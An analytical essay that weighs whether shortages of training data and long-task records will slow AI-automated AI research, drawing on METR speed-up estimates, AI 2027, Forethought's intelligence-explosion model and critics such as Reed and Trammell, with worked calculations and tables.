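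METR's finding that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before puts an upper limit on u. If AI caused the whole speed-up, at most half of the work can still be going at its old speed. That maximum would be 77% if the speed-up were 1.3 times, the low end of METR's range, and 33% if it were 3 times, the high end. A data shortage affecting 20% of the work is compatible with all of these figures, because it would limit the overall speed-up to 5 times, well above the current pace. METR could therefore find no sign of a bottleneck today even if a data shortage will limit progress later.

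The finding may also not apply to the work where data is scarcest. METR cautioned that the speed-up might apply only to well-specified tasks that a program or a language model can grade (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). Companies find these tasks the easiest to build and train on. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own (quoted in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

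The limit also comes up in arguments over AI 2027, a 2025 scenario in which AI that codes better than any human makes AI research five times as fast. According to *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, the scenario's forecasters thought people working without such AI would need 3.4 years to get from that coder to a superhuman AI researcher. A fivefold speed-up cuts this to about 8 months. If 20% of the work lacked data and stayed at human speed, while AI did the rest ten times faster, it would take about 11 months, or about 22 if half the work lacked data. One of the forecasters replied in the article's comments that their analysis already allows for such bottlenecks, though they are very uncertain.

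A company can also end the shortage by building the missing data, which took roughly 11 to 16 months in the middle case with 150 to 300 researchers. That isn't the delay to automation, because other work continues in the meantime:

delay = time to build the data − time until everything else is ready, or zero if that is negative

If better models and enough chips are two years away, a 14-month data project that starts now causes no delay. If they are six months away, it causes an eight-month delay. A company that waits to see which skills its next model lacks will start later and lose more time.

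### Whether the trend already includes better data

Many forecasters extend a trend, such as the growth in the length of tasks that AI can finish. In the 2025 essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt warns against expecting progress to outpace the trend just because companies will soon have much better training tasks. Companies have been improving their tasks all along, and Greenblatt thinks this drove a substantial part of the progress in late 2024 and 2025. A steady trend results from many hard-won advances and would have slowed without them.

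Subtracting something for a shortage of good research tasks would likewise count it twice, because AI companies were short of them throughout the period that produced the trend. A deduction makes sense only for a new obstacle, such as choosing research projects, a skill that models didn't need while they were improving at code but will need in order to work alone.

Greenblatt argues that the trend should hardly change even if companies have only just begun to invest seriously in good tasks, because the staff and money will come from other work that was nearly as useful. Greenblatt also doubts that fixing badly run training could be worth more than a fourfold increase in computing power, which is only about half a year of progress.

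Redwood Research's essay does leave room for surprises. Greenblatt counts perhaps two breakthroughs in the last 20 years that clearly broke the trend: training neural networks at a substantial scale and, less certainly, pretraining on large amounts of text. If such breakthroughs arrive at random once a decade on average, the chance of at least one in the next three years is

1 − e^(−3/10) ≈ 26%

At Greenblatt's other plausible rates, the chance of a breakthrough is 14% (for one every 20 years) and 35% (for one every 7 years). A new way of making training data could be one of these breakthroughs, but so could many other things.

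Since then, progress has been faster than a straight extrapolation predicts. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its capabilities index grew 90% faster from April 2024, and that METR's measure of task length grew 40% faster from October 2024. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, progress sped up on three of four measures. The change roughly coincides with the rise of models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length, and Greenblatt accepts that this probably pushed progress in 2025 somewhat above the trend.

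Zvi reports that Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, whereas METR's estimate for Anthropic is about 2. The gap shows that extending a trend is risky while its causes are changing. It doesn't refute the argument about training tasks, because METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI's help with research.

### The missing records of long projects

The 2025 argument that models can learn months-long work only from complete records of it came with a Monte Carlo simulation of the resulting delay. The simulation draws a random value for each uncertain input, calculates the delay, and repeats this many times to show the range of results. The inputs are rough estimates of whether companies can use the records they already have or must make new ones, how many projects a model needs to learn from, how good those projects must be, whether each increase in project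 length requires a new set of records, and whether each field of work does.

On this argument, the delay could be anything from a few years to several decades. The range is so wide because nobody knows how many records of long tasks a model would need to learn from, and a simulation can't determine that number. AI 2027 assumes that AI companies pay 20,000 employees to record themselves doing long tasks. If each finishes two six-month projects a year, that makes 40,000 records a year. A model that needs 10,000 records could start learning from them after six months, while one that needs a million would have to wait 25 years.

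METR's measurements give some idea of how the argument has held up. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes half the time. When the argument was made, horizons had been doubling about every seven months. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives horizons of 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports METR's finding of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026.

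If horizons had kept doubling every seven months from o1's 40 minutes, they would have reached about 3.3 hours by April 2026. They reached at least five times that, doubling about every 3.5 months. These figures are very uncertain. METR's range for Opus 4.6 is 5 to 66 hours, but even 5 hours would mean a doubling time under five months. The lack of long records had therefore not slowed this measure by early 2026.

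Six months of work is about 1,000 hours, roughly six more doublings from 16 hours. At 3.5 months per doubling, models would reach that length in January 2028. If the missing records begin to slow progress at 40 hours, and each doubling from then on takes twice as long, the date moves to May 2029. Both the 40-hour threshold and the size of the slowdown are assumptions. The resulting delay of 16 months is shorter than the "few years" in the argument, although a larger slowdown would produce a longer delay.

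The time horizon is also an incomplete test of the argument, because METR's tasks come with everything needed to solve them. Models could reach a 1,000-hour horizon on such tasks and still do badly at real projects.

### After AI matches human researchers

Forethought takes the point where AI matches human researchers to be the start of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI software faster and faster without a matching growth in hardware. At that point, a company would make about as much progress with only its AI systems as with only its human researchers. Working together, the two might supply ten times as much research labour as the people alone. Forethought assumes that labour accounts for about half of software progress and chips for the rest, so

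10^0.5 ≈ 3.2

Software would improve about three times as fast, and AI overall about twice as fast. METR estimates that the speed-up at Anthropic has already reached a factor of 2, even though AI still can't do the most important research alone. If both figures are roughly right, much of the speed-up is arriving before AI matches people.

Forethought isn't very worried about having too little data at this stage. Software progress means getting the same ability from less computing power and less data, and researchers can use the same data in every experiment. It is more concerned that good data will become harder to make and that old data will stop being relevant.

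Companies can now improve their data by drawing on existing human skill, either by hiring experts or by building tasks from software that people wrote. Forethought calls the best data available this way the "human-quality ceiling". In the loss-jump example, a company near the ceiling would record the best engineers it could find. To go further, it might have a model spend a hundred times as long on each fault, keep only the diagnoses that turned out to be right, and train the next model on those. This works because checking a diagnosis is easier than making one, but it uses chips that could have run other experiments.

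In many areas, companies' data is already close to the human ceiling. Forethought points out that if software progress hasn't slowed there, the effect is probably small. METR's findings suggest that progress at Anthropic has sped up, at least on well-specified tasks, which is mild evidence for a small effect.

New methods cause a separate problem. Models handle today's methods well because people have written so much about them. If AI replaced the Transformer with a design in which training fails for different reasons, most of what models had learned about loss jumps would be out of date. To make up for that, the AI would have to produce many varied examples, not just a few papers, and models often learn less from synthetic data than from human writing. The company could avoid this work by staying with familiar methods, but it would miss some of the best new ones.

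Forethought calls this delay a "paradigm tax" and expects it to disappear once AI learns from about as few examples as people do. Until then, it argues, each new method will be delayed in this way, though each advance can still take less time than the one before it. In Forethought's example, without a data bottleneck, AI would take 4 months to go from human level to somewhat above it and 1 more month to reach superintelligence. With the bottleneck, the two stages would take 6 months and 1.5 months. Forethought would be surprised if data made the whole process take more than twice as long.

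### Whether each step still takes less time

Forethought's conclusion depends on the handicap staying the same size, which is easy to test with assumed numbers. Let the first step of progress take 12 months and each later step take 0.7 times as long as the one before. The steps then add up to a finite total, however many there are:

12 ÷ (1 − 0.7) = 40 months

A constant penalty of 50% makes every step 1.5 times as long and raises the total to 60 months. But if the penalty compounds by 50% at each step, each step takes 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05 times as long as the one before, and the total has no limit.

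| Step | No penalty (months) | Constant 50% | Compounding 50% |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 12.0 | 18.0 | 18.0 |
| 2 | 8.4 | 12.6 | 18.9 |
| 3 | 5.9 | 8.8 | 19.8 |
| 4 | 4.1 | 6.2 | 20.8 |
| 5 | 2.9 | 4.3 | 21.9 |
| **First five** | **33** | **50** | **99** |
| **All steps** | **40** | **60** | **No limit** |

Progress stops accelerating once the compounding penalty reaches about 43% a step, since 0.7 × 1.43 ≈ 1. At 20% a step, progress still accelerates but takes 90 months in total. With these numbers, Forethought's guess that data would less than double the total time holds only if any compounding penalty stays below about 18% a step.

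The penalty for losing human writing seems unlikely to grow without limit. It grows at first, because the second new method builds on the first and is further from anything people have written about. But it stops growing once none of the old text is useful. If each step makes 30% of the remaining human text irrelevant, only 17% is still useful after five steps. If the penalty rises towards 50% in proportion to the text lost, the total is about 52 months, and every step is still shorter than the last.

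The penalty for improving data beyond human quality could compound, because the tasks can keep getting harder without limit. A better model needs harder tasks to practise on, and harder research tasks tend to involve longer experiments. If each generation of tasks took 50% longer to run and check than the last, and companies found no way to shorten them, the last column of the table would apply. But a better model is better at building and checking tasks. As long as that improvement keeps up with the difficulty of the tasks, the penalty is more likely to stay constant or level off.

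Data could even make progress faster than forecast. Forethought considers the possibility that data has been getting gradually harder to improve for years as it nears the human ceiling. The trend would then already include the slowdown, which would stop growing once companies had passed the ceiling. Forethought thinks a single change at the ceiling is more plausible, because making data from scratch differs in kind from collecting what people already know.

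### Data that takes calendar time to make

Reed thinks all this overstates the benefit of better learning methods, because the ability to learn from far fewer examples doesn't help a model when no relevant examples exist. Reed guesses that if the internet had never existed, making the data to teach AI to code would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour. At $100 an hour, 10 billion hours would cost $1 trillion. Reed argues that most kinds of work today are in the position coding would have been in without the internet.

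That argument is mainly about other fields, but in Transformer, Reed extends it to AI research because some of the necessary knowledge depends on studies nobody has done yet. Reed also doubts that automated researchers would be good at inventing new paradigms, and expects the whole process to take several years longer than in the fastest forecasts.

Forethought's best reply is that AI research takes place inside the company. A company has to get data on drone warfare or drug trials from elsewhere, but it can watch its own AI researchers fail, work out why, and design practice for that weakness the same day. Every experiment they run also adds to its data. This seems right for small experiments, and the company can run thousands of them at once.

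Large experiments support Reed's position. Suppose a full-size training run takes three months, and a model needs five rounds of feedback from such runs, each depending on the last, to learn which small-scale results hold up at full size. The five rounds would take 15 months, even with a million AI researchers. Trammell (2026) describes the general problem in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. More chips let a company run more experiments side by side, but the steps within each experiment still have to happen in order.

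Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, argues that research progress depends on whichever is scarcer, the supply of researchers or the technology for dividing work among them. If that technology improves as fast as the supply of researchers grows, progress accelerates as the usual models predict. If it improves more slowly, progress may accelerate less or settle at a higher constant rate. AI systems have some advantage in dividing work because they can share code, logs and context instantly. But a thousand copies of one model tend to produce the same ideas, so many may duplicate each other's work.

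Waiting for experiments adds a fixed number of months to each step, so it slows later steps more than a constant percentage penalty would. Adding three months to each step in the table gives 15, 11.4, 8.9, 7.1 and 5.9 months, or 48 in total, about the same as with the constant 50% penalty. But the tenth step takes about 3.5 months with the fixed wait, compared with 0.7 with the constant penalty. No step can be shorter than three months, so the acceleration fades and progress settles at about four steps a year.

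A forecast for the first few years can therefore look the same whether Forethought or Reed is right about what happens later. Better evidence is how long companies need to get a usable result from a new kind of data, and whether that time falls as AI does more of the work. If it stays at three months while everything else gets faster, Reed's slower course becomes more likely. AI might learn to predict the results of large runs from small ones, which would remove much of the wait.

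### How much algorithmic progress is really better data

Forecasts of an intelligence explosion usually assume that past progress in algorithms will continue once AI does the research. Researchers measure this progress by how much less computing power a model needs to reach the same ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the computing power needed falls about sixfold each year. The paper measures the effect of computing power by comparing models with the same "training recipe", meaning the same algorithms and data, so its estimate of algorithmic progress also includes improvements in data.

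Other estimates vary widely, partly because they measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists several of about threefold or fourfold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives 16-fold to 60-fold a year because it includes later training and tracks the models that reached each level of ability with the least computing power. Better data may have helped some of those models. As Transformer notes, smaller companies can multiply their effective computing power severalfold by training on the output of larger models.

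Forethought considers it quite plausible that a large fraction of the measured gains comes from better data. Dwarkesh Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, goes further. He says models have improved mainly because companies gave them more and better data, and that there has been little clear progress in how much they learn from each example.

Figures from Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, show how much models can improve after pretraining. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026), a Chinese article, reports Kaplan's comparison of pretraining loss with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

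| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points with almost no change in pretraining. GPT-4.5 gained only 10 points, despite much better pretraining. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 140, though their loss was nearly the same. Kaplan attributes such gains to large-scale reinforcement learning, which requires tasks and graders. But companies also improved their training methods and spent more on chips for reinforcement learning, so the 22 points are not all due to data.

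Anthropic's statements about computing power also don't show how much of the improvement came from data. Most of its 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports McCandlish's view that much recent progress came from algorithms and not just from more computing power. Pretraining hasn't stalled, however. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that an unreleased Anthropic model from November has a much lower pretraining loss than earlier ones.

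The study that comes closest to separating the two gives data a small share. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimated the gains from individual changes to language models between 2012 and 2023. Together they made training 6,930 times as efficient, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000 for total progress. The unexplained factor is about 3.2, which could come from better selection of data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, or many small innovations. Because the factors multiply, their shares depend on their logarithms:

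ln 3.2 ÷ ln 22,000 ≈ 12%

If this is right, better data accounted for at most about 12% of the progress in those years. But the period ended before companies spent heavily on reinforcement learning tasks, so data's share has probably risen since. The study also found that most of the gains came from changes that help more as models get larger, especially the move to the Transformer. An intelligence explosion would gain less from such changes with a fixed supply of chips. Forethought counts this problem as a shortage of computing power.

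*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) divides progress differently, into methods shared across the industry and methods specific to one company, and finds that the two contributed about equally to making smaller models more capable. Better public datasets would count as shared progress and private training tasks as company-specific, so data could account for a small or large share of both.

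An analyst can allow for the uncertainty with two numbers: the share d of past progress that came from better data, and the pace k at which data will keep improving, compared with the past. If algorithms keep improving at their old pace, each step takes longer by a factor of

1 ÷ (1 − d + d × k)

The next table applies this to the 40 months in the earlier example.

| Share of past progress due to data | Data improves half as fast | Data improves a fifth as fast |
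|---:|---:|---:|
| 12% | 43 months | 44 months |
| 50% | 53 months | 67 months |
| 80% | 67 months | 111 months |

Only the last case more than doubles the time, so Forethought's guess holds unless data caused most past progress and also becomes very hard to improve.

The table assumes that steps still shorten by the same ratio, and that may be wrong. Forecasters use a number called r for how many times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. If r is above 1, AI researchers improve software faster than improvements become harder to find, and progress accelerates. Suppose r is 1.2 and better data supplied half of it. If data improvements simply take twice as much effort from now on, r stays at 1.2 and the delay is a constant one, as Forethought expects. But if each doubling of effort improves data only half as much as before,

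r = 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9

and progress no longer accelerates at all. Forethought accepts this logic for computing power, where it says that a halving of r could very plausibly block an intelligence explosion. The same would be true of data if its share of past progress were large.

A company could directly measure how much of the improvement in models comes from data. It would train four small models with equal computing power, one for each combination of 2023 or 2026 algorithms with 2023 or 2026 data. If the new data with the old algorithms gives most of the improvement, forecasts based on algorithmic progress predict too fast a pace. The test would miss any gains that appear only in large models, so the company would have to repeat it at several model sizes.
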